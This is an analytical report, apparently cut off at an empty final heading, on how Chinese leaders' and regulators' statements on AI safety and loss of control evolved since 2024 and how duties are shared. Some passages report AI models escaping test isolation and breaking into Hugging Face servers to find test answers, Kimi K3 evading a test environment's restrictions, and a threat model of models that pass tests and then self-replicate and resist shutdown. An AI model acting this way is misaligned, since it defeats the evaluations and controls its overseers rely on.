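# AI Safety in Chinese Policy: How Official Views Have Changed Since 2024 and Who Is Made Responsible

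## Who makes AI policy in China, and what its words for safety mean

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through Communist Party decisions, government regulations and technical standards, which build on general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. For years, officials who wrote about "AI safety" mostly meant keeping content politically acceptable, protecting data and maintaining public order. Since 2024, Party leaders, regulators and standards bodies have also raised the concern that people could lose control of AI systems themselves. They have called on government, companies, industry bodies, research institutes and the public to share the work of preventing harm. How much this changes in practice depends on who issued each text, its rank and what its terms mean. The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and the terms for "controllable" and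 "loss of control" are nearly as flexible.

### The bodies that matter

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) stands above the state, and ministries compete to turn its wishes into policy. These are the bodies that count most for AI:

- The Politburo, the circle of top Party leaders under Xi Jinping, sets priorities. Roughly every six weeks it holds a study session on one policy question, with a lecture by an outside expert and a speech by Xi. The session of April 2025 was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018, according to the notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the state news agency's report.
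- The Central Committee, a larger Party body, meets in "plenums" and adopts decisions that fix the government's general direction.
- The State Council is roughly a cabinet. It issued the national AI development plan of 2017.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, and wrote the first binding AI rules.
- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC and writes many of the technical standards for AI.
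- CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, also sits under the CAC and publishes AI risk guidance together with TC260.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) looks after industrial and commercial technology. Its research academy, CAICT, studies and tests AI, and CAICT's experts have worked closely with the CAC.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planner, and weighs new regulation against growth.
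- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) deals with research, and has an expert committee on AI ethics and governance.

The agency leading AI policy has changed since 2017. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) ties the changes to how confident China's leaders felt about Chinese technology and the economy. MOST coordinated the 2017 plan, when the aim was growth and the CAC had a marginal role. The CAC took over from 2020, as confidence rose and recommendation algorithms were selecting news and products for hundreds of millions of people. Then ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during an economic slump, and Chinese developers turned out to be behind. The NDRC gained influence as a counterweight to the CAC. Part of the evidence for this is that the NDRC signed the July 2023 rules for generative AI right after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Signature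 order is one measure of influence in the Chinese system, and budgets and careers depend on it. But it is weak evidence of who makes day-to-day decisions, and Singer and Sheehan leave open which agency has led since early 2025.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reconstructs the process. Officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China first brought an issue to the Central Committee. Once the Committee approved it for regulation, the officials wrote the draft, often with experts from think tanks under other ministries. They then brought in those ministries as co-signatories, which gave the ministries a stake in enforcement. Sheehan saw no sign that Xi Jinping managed the details. State media did not describe him as directing the rules, and many provisions originated with academics and think tanks.

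### How official texts rank

Leaders' speeches and Party decisions set direction. They impose no duties on companies, but no ministry will openly contradict them. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng, a researcher at the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counts plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. State Council plans and "opinions" (a formal type of policy document) come next and assign work to ministries and local governments. Unlike all of these, laws from the National People's Congress, the legislature, and departmental rules from the CAC and other ministries are binding. Standards, technical documents and frameworks rank below them and are mostly non-binding guidance.

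Regulation of recommendation algorithms proceeded from the top down. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, among many other things, in an outline on law and society. In September 2021 the CAC and eight other bodies issued general guidance on algorithms. The binding rules followed on 31 December 2021.

Policy moves from the bottom up just as often. TC260 published a technical document on the safety of generative AI services in February 2024 and turned it into a draft national standard that May. The final version is dated April 2025 and became public two months later, according to a survey of such standards by CSET (2025). A voluntary document like this can constrain companies well before it becomes a standard. Developers of public chatbots must register with the government, and according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*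 (2025), registration includes testing the model with a bank of questions about the risks in TC260's document. A company that ignored the voluntary guidance would therefore have trouble launching its product.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that after the 2023 rules the CAC did not rush to write more binding law, and instead kept its influence through TC260's yearly risk framework. New binding and technical rules have since followed, including rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) and companion chatbots, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026). However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents rather than regulation.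 A sentence about catastrophe in a TC260 framework is therefore good evidence of what regulators and their experts are thinking about, but it does not show that developers are required to do anything.

### One word for safety and security

Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, uses the perception system of a car to show that anquan covers both safety and security. The car may be dangerous even when every part of the system works, because the system's performance has limits. In English that is a safety risk. An attacker may also break into the system remotely or poison its training data, which is a security risk. A Chinese engineer can write anquan fengxian (安全风险) for both. Roughly, safety is about harm the system does to its surroundings, while security is about harm done to the system from outside. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants engineers to adopt a separate word for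 security, anbao (安保), partly because the research field of "safety-security co-assurance" translates into Chinese as something like "safety-safety co-assurance". English readers saw a change of mission when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but a Chinese reader would see no change if both names were translated with anquan.

In policy, the word also covers national security, food safety and control of what people read. China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, examined the CAC's standard for generative AI, which lists 31 "safety and security" risks. The first are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. China Media Project concludes that foreign researchers are too quick to assume they share an aim with Chinese companies that promise "AI safety".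 The warning is fair for this standard, although the group acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international ones.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) reaches a similar view by mapping the links between terms in American, European and Chinese policy texts. On the Chinese map, anquan is at the centre, close to words about stability. The paper infers that Chinese policy removes the distinction between technical safety and national security. This inference is a bit too strong, because a word that means both "safety" and "security" will tend to be near the centre of any such map, whatever the drafters intended. Anquan's closeness to words about stability is better evidence.

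Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choice can look like a change of policy. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable", as translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). In 2025 he asked for "safety, reliability, and controllability", in CSET's translation. The Chinese formula is the same, but someone who read only the translations could conclude that Xi had moved from security to safety. Both translations are defensible, since the formula came right after a mention of national security in 2018 and right after a call for systems of risk warning and emergency response in 2025.

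The Party's own translators have also had to choose between "safety" and "security". In July 2024 a plenum called for oversight of AI anquan, which the official English version translates as "safety". Concordia AI notes that translations of some earlier documents used "security". The official translation carries more weight than an outsider's, but it is still a choice of English word. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, looked instead at where the clause appears in the Chinese text, near food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, and inferred that the drafters meant large-scale threats to the public. Looking at the surrounding items is the sounder method. When they don't make the meaning clear, some translators print both words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

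### "Controllable" and "loss of control"

Xi's speech of April 2025 uses kekong (可控), "controllable", in two senses. Xi first asked for an "autonomously controllable" base of AI hardware and software, meaning high-end chips and basic software that China masters itself and no foreign government can cut off. Later, while discussing monitoring and emergencies, he asked for AI to be controllable. Sheehan judged from context that leaders' earlier uses of the formula "safe, reliable and controllable" referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology, rather than to how the systems themselves behave. The word "controllable" alone in a Party text is therefore not a sign of worry about runaway AI. An explicit reference to human control is a stronger sign. An early example appears in the ethical norms that MOST's expert committee issued in September 2021, which asked that AI remain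 under human control at all times.

Shikong (失控), "loss of control", can mean what a Western researcher would expect, an AI system that acts outside human direction and that people cannot stop or correct. Liu and Yang (2026), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, a study of the structure of Chinese AI policy, use it for a much more ordinary problem, in which a company collects data lawfully and users then misuse it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to a third use in TC260's 2025 framework, which warns of loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Terrorists could extract that knowledge from a model even if the model follows its instructions.

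Western researchers use "frontier" for the most capable current general-purpose models, and "frontier risk" for the very large harms that such models might cause or help to cause. A model might, for example, guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or carry out cyberattacks on a scale that no human group could manage. In a loss of control, the danger comes from the system's own conduct. In the usual account, training leaves a system with aims its developers did not intend. It behaves well in tests, then gathers resources or copies itself to other machines, and by the time people notice, they can no longer shut it down or correct it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and how soon it could happen. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls "safety" a nebulous idea and notes that states disagree about parts of it, such as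 bias and misinformation, but agree relatively more that a loss of control should be avoided. Foreign governments would therefore learn more from a clear Chinese statement about shikong (loss of control) in this sense than from another statement about anquan (safety or security).

### The position before 2024

Before 2024 there were few such statements. The binding rules of 2022 and 2023 dealt with something else, and their history explains why.

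The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, grew out of a Party backlash in 2017 against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Algorithms chose what appeared in users' feeds, and the Party saw that it was losing its power to set the public agenda. The rules require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and manually adjust lists of trending topics. While officials were drafting the rules, journalists and academics exposed how algorithms pushed food delivery workers to rush dangerously. The drafters added protections for workers, along with limits on price discrimination and a right to switch off recommendations. The rules also created a registry where developers of algorithms that can sway or mobilise the public must disclose their training data and file a self-assessment of anquan.

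The CAC finished its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, five days before ChatGPT appeared, and they took effect in January 2023. They require labels on content that could mislead, make users register under their real names and forbid fake news. By April 2023 the CAC had drafted new rules for generative AI, which required training data and output to be true and accurate. No developer of a language model could guarantee this. Scholars objected publicly and the search company Baidu lobbied privately, and the final version of July 2023 was much milder.

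All three sets of rules call for some form of anquan assessment. According to Sheehan, the assessments in the first two were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed people's economic and social rights. Liu and Yang collected 42 national policy texts from January 2017 to April 2024 and coded them by topic. Of 64 codings, 35 (55%) fell under data protection, 15 (23%) under algorithms, 12 under general governance and 2 under computing power. The data share is high partly because they searched for texts with keywords such as "data", "network" and "information" and counted general data laws. Their scheme had no category for catastrophic risk, so the count does not show how often that risk came up.

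Other evidence suggests that it came up rarely, and only in non-binding texts. The MOST committee's 2021 norms included a line about human control, which Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated in October 2023. Some Chinese scientists had gone much further by then. Gao Wen, who gave the lecture at the Politburo's 2018 session, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that an AI able to improve itself would by default end in catastrophe. TC260 took a first step in February 2024 with a technical document that advised developers to watch for "long-term risks" such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. The document set no concrete tests for these risks, and the draft national standard three months later left them out. Ng pointed out that regulators could ask for such tests in the self-assessments that developers already file.

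## What China's leaders have said about losing control of AI since 2024

In February 2024, when TC260 advised developers to watch for deception and self-replication, China's top leaders were still speaking about AI safety in general terms. Xi Jinping does not seem to have specifically mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in public until July 2026. The leaders' statements gradually became more specific, and analysts disagree about why. The leaders may fear runaway systems, fear for the Party's authority or want to look responsible abroad.

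### From oversight to early warning, 2024 and 2025

The Central Committee's decision at the Third Plenum of July 2024 included a clause on "instituting oversight systems to ensure AI safety", as quoted in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Xi had asked for safe AI in 2018, and the plenum made it a task for the state. The clause does not specify what dangers the oversight should prevent, and it does not mention human control.

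Six months later Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding is China's top science and technology official and one of seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), he called unchecked international competition over AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected danger. No Chinese leader had used the term for AI competition before, and when officials used it about finance, government action tended to accompany it. Ding also denied that safety and development conflict: "if the braking system isn't under control, you can't step on the accelerator". The speech is better evidence of worry about a race between countries than of worry about losing control of AI.

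Meanwhile, officials were writing AI into emergency planning. A revised National Emergency Response Plan, released on 25 February 2025, lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, next to animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Concordia AI reports that three days later, at a Politburo study session on building "a safer China", Xi treated AI as part of national security and grouped it with disasters, industrial accidents, and food and drug safety. This fits Sheehan's view that the plenum's drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind.

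The Politburo then held a session devoted to AI on 25 April 2025. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the Chinese government had not used about AI before, according to Concordia AI. He also asked for systems of "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". The plenum had asked only for oversight, whereas these systems would also require officials to detect problems and plan how to respond. The stated goal was still AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, the same wording used in 2018. The official summary of the session did not mention generative AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most tasks) or a system that escapes its operators' control.

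Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist who had rarely discussed large models in public, lectured to the Politburo in April 2025. That July, he told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that AI that controls its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He may have given the Politburo the same warning, but the official summary does not mention it.

Ten days before the April session, the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay on national security in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. AI was the only technology Chen named in a passage on technological change. The essay also repeats the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable", which Concordia AI suggests is a sign that Chen was concerned about loss of control. This seems to read too much into the slogan. Chen was also complaining that advanced countries want to stop latecomers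 from catching up, so "controllable" could just as well mean free of dependence on other countries.

Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranked leader, opened WAIC on 26 July 2025. He said that the "risks and challenges brought by AI are drawing widespread attention" and that humanity should always control AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found little change from Li's speech at the 2024 conference, although the government did not publish the full remarks, which went into more depth. The main new element was a proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation, which became WAICO a year later.

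### "Loss of control" reaches Xi's speeches

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "industries of the future". Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, gave the lecture (Xinhua, 2026). Six months earlier, Yu had warned publicly that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The session was mainly about growth, and Xinhua's English summary, *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), begins with China's comparative advantages and competitive edge.

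In the published text of his speech (2026), Xi set five tasks, the last of which was governance. He asked officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, listing "technology out of control" (jishu shikong, 技术失控) first, followed by breaches of ethics and misuse of data. He again asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time for all future industries, and wanted regulation that keeps those industries both lively and orderly. The new element was the word shikong, which Xi used before senior Chinese officials, with no foreign opinion to win over. But he applied it to new technology in general and did not explain what getting out of control would look like.

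Xi returned to the subject on 8 July 2026, at a national science and technology conference that combined an awards ceremony with meetings of the two national academies and the China Association for Science and Technology. Xi said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming more apparent, and asked officials to track new technologies closely and keep science "safe and controllable". Neither phrase was new, since Yu had called AI a double-edged sword a year earlier and "safe and controllable" shortens the 2018 formula. But Xi, speaking to the country's scientists, now presented the risks of AI as a problem that was already growing.

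### The Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026

Nine days later Xi gave the keynote at WAIC, in person for the first time. His fullest speeches on AI had until then been to the Politburo, and outsiders had mostly seen summaries. The government published the whole text of this one, and the official English version is Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*. Xi began with four questions for humanity, including "How to get along with thinking machines?", and then made four points. The second was about safety, and nearly every phrase in it had been used before.

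Xi first asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework uses "inherent" for flaws in the technology itself and "secondary" for wider effects on society, including AI escaping human control. The Framework's third class is harm from how people use AI, which Xi addressed in his next sentence by asking for the prevention of "abuses and malicious use". According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Framework had included an explicit loss-of-control scenario since September 2024, almost two years before Xi's speech. The likeliest explanation for the overlap is that the speech's drafters borrowed from the Framework, and the idea seems to have passed from a standards committee to the head of state.

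The next request was for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". This is the same list as in April 2025, which Xi had already repeated in January. The wording is now standard, and ministries will treat it as an instruction, but it sets no deadline and does not specify what the systems should monitor.

All this should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The principle goes back to the ethics norms of 2021. Xi's personal statement gave it the highest backing but left it vague. Human control might mean that an operator can always shut a system down, or that people rather than algorithms make the decisions that shape others' lives.

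At the end of the same passage, Xi said that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and should not place one country's security above another's. Xi named nobody, but Qing Yuan (2026), in a *Qiushi* article on the problems of global AI governance, more directly accused "certain countries" of treating AI as a security matter and repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls. The target is evidently the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The complaint is somewhat inconsistent with China's own practice, since Xi had himself placed AI within national security in February 2025. It also makes the passage, including its sentence about human control, hard for Washington to endorse.

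The phrase "loss of control" appears only near the end of the text, where Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". It follows a remark about AI "advancing at a staggering speed". Xi may have meant either a system that acts outside human direction or a technology that is changing faster than governments can regulate it.

China's state media did not at first treat human control as the main news. A Xinhua commentary of 17 July 2026 restated the safety point almost word for word, but replaced Xi's call for AI to remain "always under human control" with the older phrase "safe and controllable". It also left out loss of control and the complaint about national security. A week later, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website included the full sentence on human control. The difference suggests that in July not every propaganda office had to use the new wording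 yet.

### Was it the first time?

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called the speech Xi's "first known mention of loss of control risks specific to AI". She was writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short responses to the conference.

The earlier statements support this, but only narrowly. In 2018 and April 2025, Xi asked only for controllable AI. In January 2026 he used the word shikong, as Arcesati acknowledges, but about emerging technology as a whole. He surely had AI in mind as one of those technologies, so July was less of a change from January than "first" suggests. The passage from 8 July that *Qiushi* quoted again used the words "safe and controllable".

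The claim covers only Xi's known remarks, and he may have said more at sessions for which only summaries exist. TC260 had already described the risk in 2024, and Li had spoken of human control in 2025. Xi's remarks in July 2026 added his higher rank and more publicity.

### The answer to American calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 American technology leaders called for slower AI development, and researchers at the American developer Anthropic warned that more powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. On 15 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the calls and how China assesses the risks. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), the spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" because AI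 is developing at incredible speed. Guo repeated Xi's phrase about inherent and secondary risks and pointed to version 3.0 of TC260's Framework, released the day before.

Two months after Shanghai, concern about losing control had become part of a routine answer to the press. Guo did not take up the proposal to slow down, at least in Xinhua's account, but said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. According to Thorbecke's (2026) Bloomberg column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing also dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

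In another essay published that weekend, state security minister Chen Yixin listed six main risks from AI, including one to China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He also warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The urgent problem for him was what foreigners might do to China with AI. This is compatible with concern about runaway systems, but it calls for a different remedy, because a country that fears its rival's models has a reason to build its own faster.

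### What the leadership means by control

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's collection, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the Shanghai speech and attributes it to the progress of Chinese AI. Lu argues that while Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate only their applications. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, a government that wants to lead must engage with the concerns of foreign scientists and customers. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

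The timing fits Lu's argument. The Politburo's AI session of April 2025 came a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the world with its models, and the Shanghai speech coincided with the release of Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The argument also agrees with Singer and Sheehan's finding that regulators became stricter when leaders felt confident about Chinese technology. But part of Lu's evidence is weak, because Lu singles out the need for an early warning system, which Xi had already asked for in April 2025. The effect of better Chinese models is also hard to separate from that of more alarming behaviour by models everywhere, since both changes happened over the same period.

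Arcesati accepts that something changed, but doubts that the leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Arcesati thinks the reference to inherent risks could be a sign of such a worry, because it may point to flaws in the models' design. (The word "secondary" is the better clue under TC260's scheme, which classes escape from human control as a secondary risk.) But Arcesati cites an essay that *Qiushi* published the day before the speech as evidence against this reading.

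In that essay, Wen Ping (2026) argues that technology must always remain a human tool. Wen fears that people may stop judging for themselves and defer to algorithms, or that their work may shrink to labelling data for machines. Wen sees the deepest danger in AI deciding who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question it. Wen draws on Marx's view that machines extend human powers and should not rule people, and on Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that a person should not be reduced to a single use. Wen's remedies are laws, ethics reviews, company liability and public education. Wen does not mention AI systems deceiving their developers or resisting being switched off. Xi's line that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity" came a day later, so it is reasonable to read the two together. On that reading, "human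 control" covers far more than runaway AI.

*Qiushi* has since published something much closer to the researchers' meaning. The first example, a commentary on its website on 24 July, was about an accident in the United States. OpenAI had barred two of its models from the internet while they took a hacking test. The models broke out of their isolation, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and got into its servers. Zhong Yan (2026) compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong explained how a capable system with a narrow goal can do harm without malice, and called loss of control a real risk. Zhong then blamed the United States, saying that the market leads there and safety gets less attention, and quoted Xi on human control.

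In November, Qing Yuan went further, writing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. In the course of an "intelligence explosion", Qing wrote, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations (misalignment) and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that Qing does not ask anyone to slow down.

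Arcesati's doubt was therefore well founded in July but is somewhat less so now. Misalignment is clearly an acceptable subject for the Party's main theory journal, whose readers include officials across the country. But Qing gave it one sentence in a long article that spends more space on unequal access to AI and rivalry between states. No leader has yet used similar language in a published speech.

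Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China focuses more on what regulators will do than on what Xi believes. Schaefer noticed that Xi renewed China's support for open-source AI, even though powerful open models are riskier to release and companies need revenue to pay for training. Xi is not ready to give up the users that free Chinese models win abroad. Schaefer still expects regulators to require more testing before release and set stricter rules on what developers may publish.

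These predictions are useful because people can check them, but Xi's call for laws does not by itself make them much more likely. In March 2025 China's legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. A general AI law was still at the research stage in August 2026, when a senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. Narrower rules are a safer basis for Schaefer's forecast, because the CAC can issue them without waiting for the legislature.

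A fourth reading focuses on the Party's own survival. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. Samm Sacks (2026), a researcher at New America and Johns Hopkins University, disputes a stronger version that Western commentators often repeat, that Americans work to protect humanity while China protects only the Party. Sacks made this case in a November 2026 Financial Times article, which the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic, and argued that opponents of new American safeguards use the contrast as an excuse.

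Sacks concedes that Party control and censorship are central to Chinese AI regulation, and that the government reviews chatbots mainly to check that they comply with content rules. Chen's September essay described hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours as a form of cognitive warfare. But Sacks points to other pressures. Chinese rules often follow domestic incidents, because the Party has to respond to public demands to keep power. Protests by taxi drivers in Wuhan against Baidu's driverless cars, for example, drew the leadership's attention. And a CAC-linked report on frontier AI risks, published in September 2026, at first looks like an American or European safety memo. It covers risks ranging from attacks on power grids and hospitals to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

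This is good evidence that Chinese institutions take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but weaker evidence of what the leaders think. Sacks's evidence on superintelligence comes from a technical report, while the evidence on political control comes from a minister and from binding rules. Higher-ranking Chinese texts tend to focus more on order and less on runaway AI. The Shanghai speech is the main exception so far, but it is brief and ambiguous.

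### How to tell conviction from diplomacy

China's leaders could be sincerely worried about losing control of AI and also find it diplomatically useful to say so. Xi's audience in Shanghai included many governments from developing countries, to which China was offering training and a new organisation. Promising safe AI and criticising American carelessness both make that offer more attractive. The useful evidence of sincerity is therefore behaviour that diplomacy alone would not explain.

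One such sign is what leaders say at home. If the language were meant only for foreigners, it should be rare in speeches to Party officials. At the January session, Xi spoke to Chinese leaders about technology getting out of control, which is modest evidence that the concern is sincere. A Central Committee decision that named loss of control of AI and assigned a ministry to prevent it would be much stronger evidence.

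Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than official statements of how seriously China's leaders take the risk of losing control of AI. Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. If regulators delayed an important Chinese model because it had failed a test for deception or self-replication, they would be giving up something of value in a race they want to win. Stricter testing in general would prove less, because the authorities might only be checking for banned political content. Limits on releasing open models are also ambiguous. Arcesati points out that talk of such limits could reflect fear of misaligned AI or a wish to keep Chinese know-how at home. A large increase in funding for alignment research would be easier to interpret, since such research has little value for censorship or trade.

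Incidents with Chinese models offer another test. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026. Zhong Yan had been eager to explain the OpenAI case and draw a lesson about American policy from it. An equally frank account of Kimi K3 in *Qiushi* that criticized Moonshot or its regulators would be hard to dismiss as propaganda.

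The last kind of evidence would come from negotiations. Qing Yuan proposed that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. That order makes sense diplomatically, but it would be odd for a government that thought human survival might soon be at stake. After meeting Xi in November 2026, President Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and China's account of the meeting gave little detail. If Chinese negotiators offered to share test results on loss of control, or to let outsiders verify limits on Chinese developers, they would be making a real sacrifice to reduce the risk.

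## What shared responsibility for AI safety means in Chinese policy texts

Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but did not say who in China should provide them. Other policy texts contain part of the answer. In the Chinese originals, the state makes the decisions and assigns duties to everyone else. Companies are given most of the work and considerable influence over the details, while the public has a small role and little influence. English accounts often call this approach "multi-stakeholder" governance, which can mislead because it suggests that companies, scientists and citizens all help decide what counts as safe.

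### Three Chinese phrases

The wording "multi-stakeholder safety governance structure" does not seem to come from any official text. The closest Chinese original is a line from August 2025 in which the State Council asked for a 多元协同的人工智能治理格局, roughly "a pattern of AI governance in which many parties coordinate". Three short phrases tend to become "multi-stakeholder", or something like it, in English:

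- Duoyuan gongzhi (多元共治) means "multi-party co-governance".
- Duoyuan xietong (多元协同) means "multi-party coordination".
- Gongzhi gongxiang (共治共享) means "joint governance and shared benefits".

None of these phrases contains a word for "stakeholder". Duoyuan means "plural" or "diverse" and does not imply that the parties have interests that entitle them to a say. Chinese does have a literal equivalent of "multi-stakeholder", duo liyi xiangguanfang (多利益相关方), which is common in discussions of internet governance.

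### The AI Plus Opinions

Two of the phrases appear in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus Opinions, a plan for spreading AI through the whole economy. Duoyuan gongzhi is in the heading of a passage that tells officials to use AI for workplace safety inspections, disaster relief, policing and the control of online information. Because the passage is about governing with AI, it is a less obvious source of the English phrase than its heading on safety governance suggests. In the State Council's Chinese text, the many parties are natural persons, digital humans (computer-generated characters) and intelligent robots. The public safety system is mianxiang (面向), "oriented towards", these parties, which means that it watches over them rather than being run by them.

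The safety of AI itself comes up in item 14, near the end. The State Council asks for protection against black-box models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic discrimination, and repeats Xi's request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It then calls for "government guidance and industry self-discipline" and for AI governance that is "dynamic, agile, diverse, and collaborative", in CSET's translation. The last two adjectives translate duoyuan xietong. Item 14 gives a role only to government and industry, not to researchers, users or the public, and it does not explain what self-discipline requires.

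The Opinions mention society as a whole only in the closing paragraph on implementation, which tells officials to use propaganda to create "a good atmosphere of collective participation throughout society", meaning participation in spreading AI. The NDRC coordinates the plan under the Party's leadership, and the targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Opinions set no comparable target for safety, so officials who have to report on both will find it much easier to show progress on adoption.

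Two weeks after the State Council published the Opinions, a commentary in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, blurred the distinction between the two passages. *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern* (2025) presents "multi-party co-governance" as the answer to black-box models, deepfakes and leaks of private data, although the State Council had used that phrase for AI in public safety. The commentary proposes a "four-in-one" system that would combine laws that balance innovation and risk; a public safety system for people, robots and digital humans; joint governance of cyberspace with stronger content review; and emergency response by people and machines together.

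The four parts of "four-in-one" are areas of government work, not partners. The list does not distinguish a developer's duties from those of a hospital that buys its model. The English version uses "multi-stakeholder" only for the public safety system, where the stakeholders include robots.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets the government's agenda for 2026 to 2030. It combines the phrases into 多元协同共治, "multi-party coordinated co-governance". The combined phrase appears in a sentence about safety supervision for new technologies and new kinds of business in general. The planners probably had mainly AI in mind, since the next two sentences are about it.

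Under the Plan, the government is to "explore" rules for determining the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users. "Explore" (tansuo, 探索) usually marks an early stage in Chinese policy, so in March 2026 there was still no general rule for dividing responsibility among them. For example, if a hospital adapts a company's model and a doctor relies on its wrong diagnosis, the Plan does not specify how much of the blame falls on the company, the hospital and the doctor.

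The 15th Five-Year Plan devotes more space to AI safety than the previous plan, which mentioned AI safety technology only briefly. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), much of the new text strengthens existing systems such as algorithm registration and safety assessments. The planners also want to manage risks over the whole life of an AI system. The only concrete dangers they name are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Concordia AI considers it sensible to avoid naming specific risks in a document that has to stay relevant for five years. This is reasonable, but it leaves no way to judge in 2030 whether a given ministry or company did its part.

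Officials took similar positions elsewhere at the same annual meetings of the legislature and its advisory body. The NDRC promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The premier's annual work report called for "improving AI governance", the first time such a report had mentioned the subject. The MIIT minister told reporters that AI must remain under people's control.

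At least one local government also uses this wording. The Chongqing Development and Reform Commission's *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, a draft AI plan for a large south-western city, has a chapter on keeping AI safe and controllable. The chapter's last section, after those on law, risk prevention and technical foundations, is headed "Build a multi-party coordinated governance pattern".

### Who has which duty in Framework 3.0

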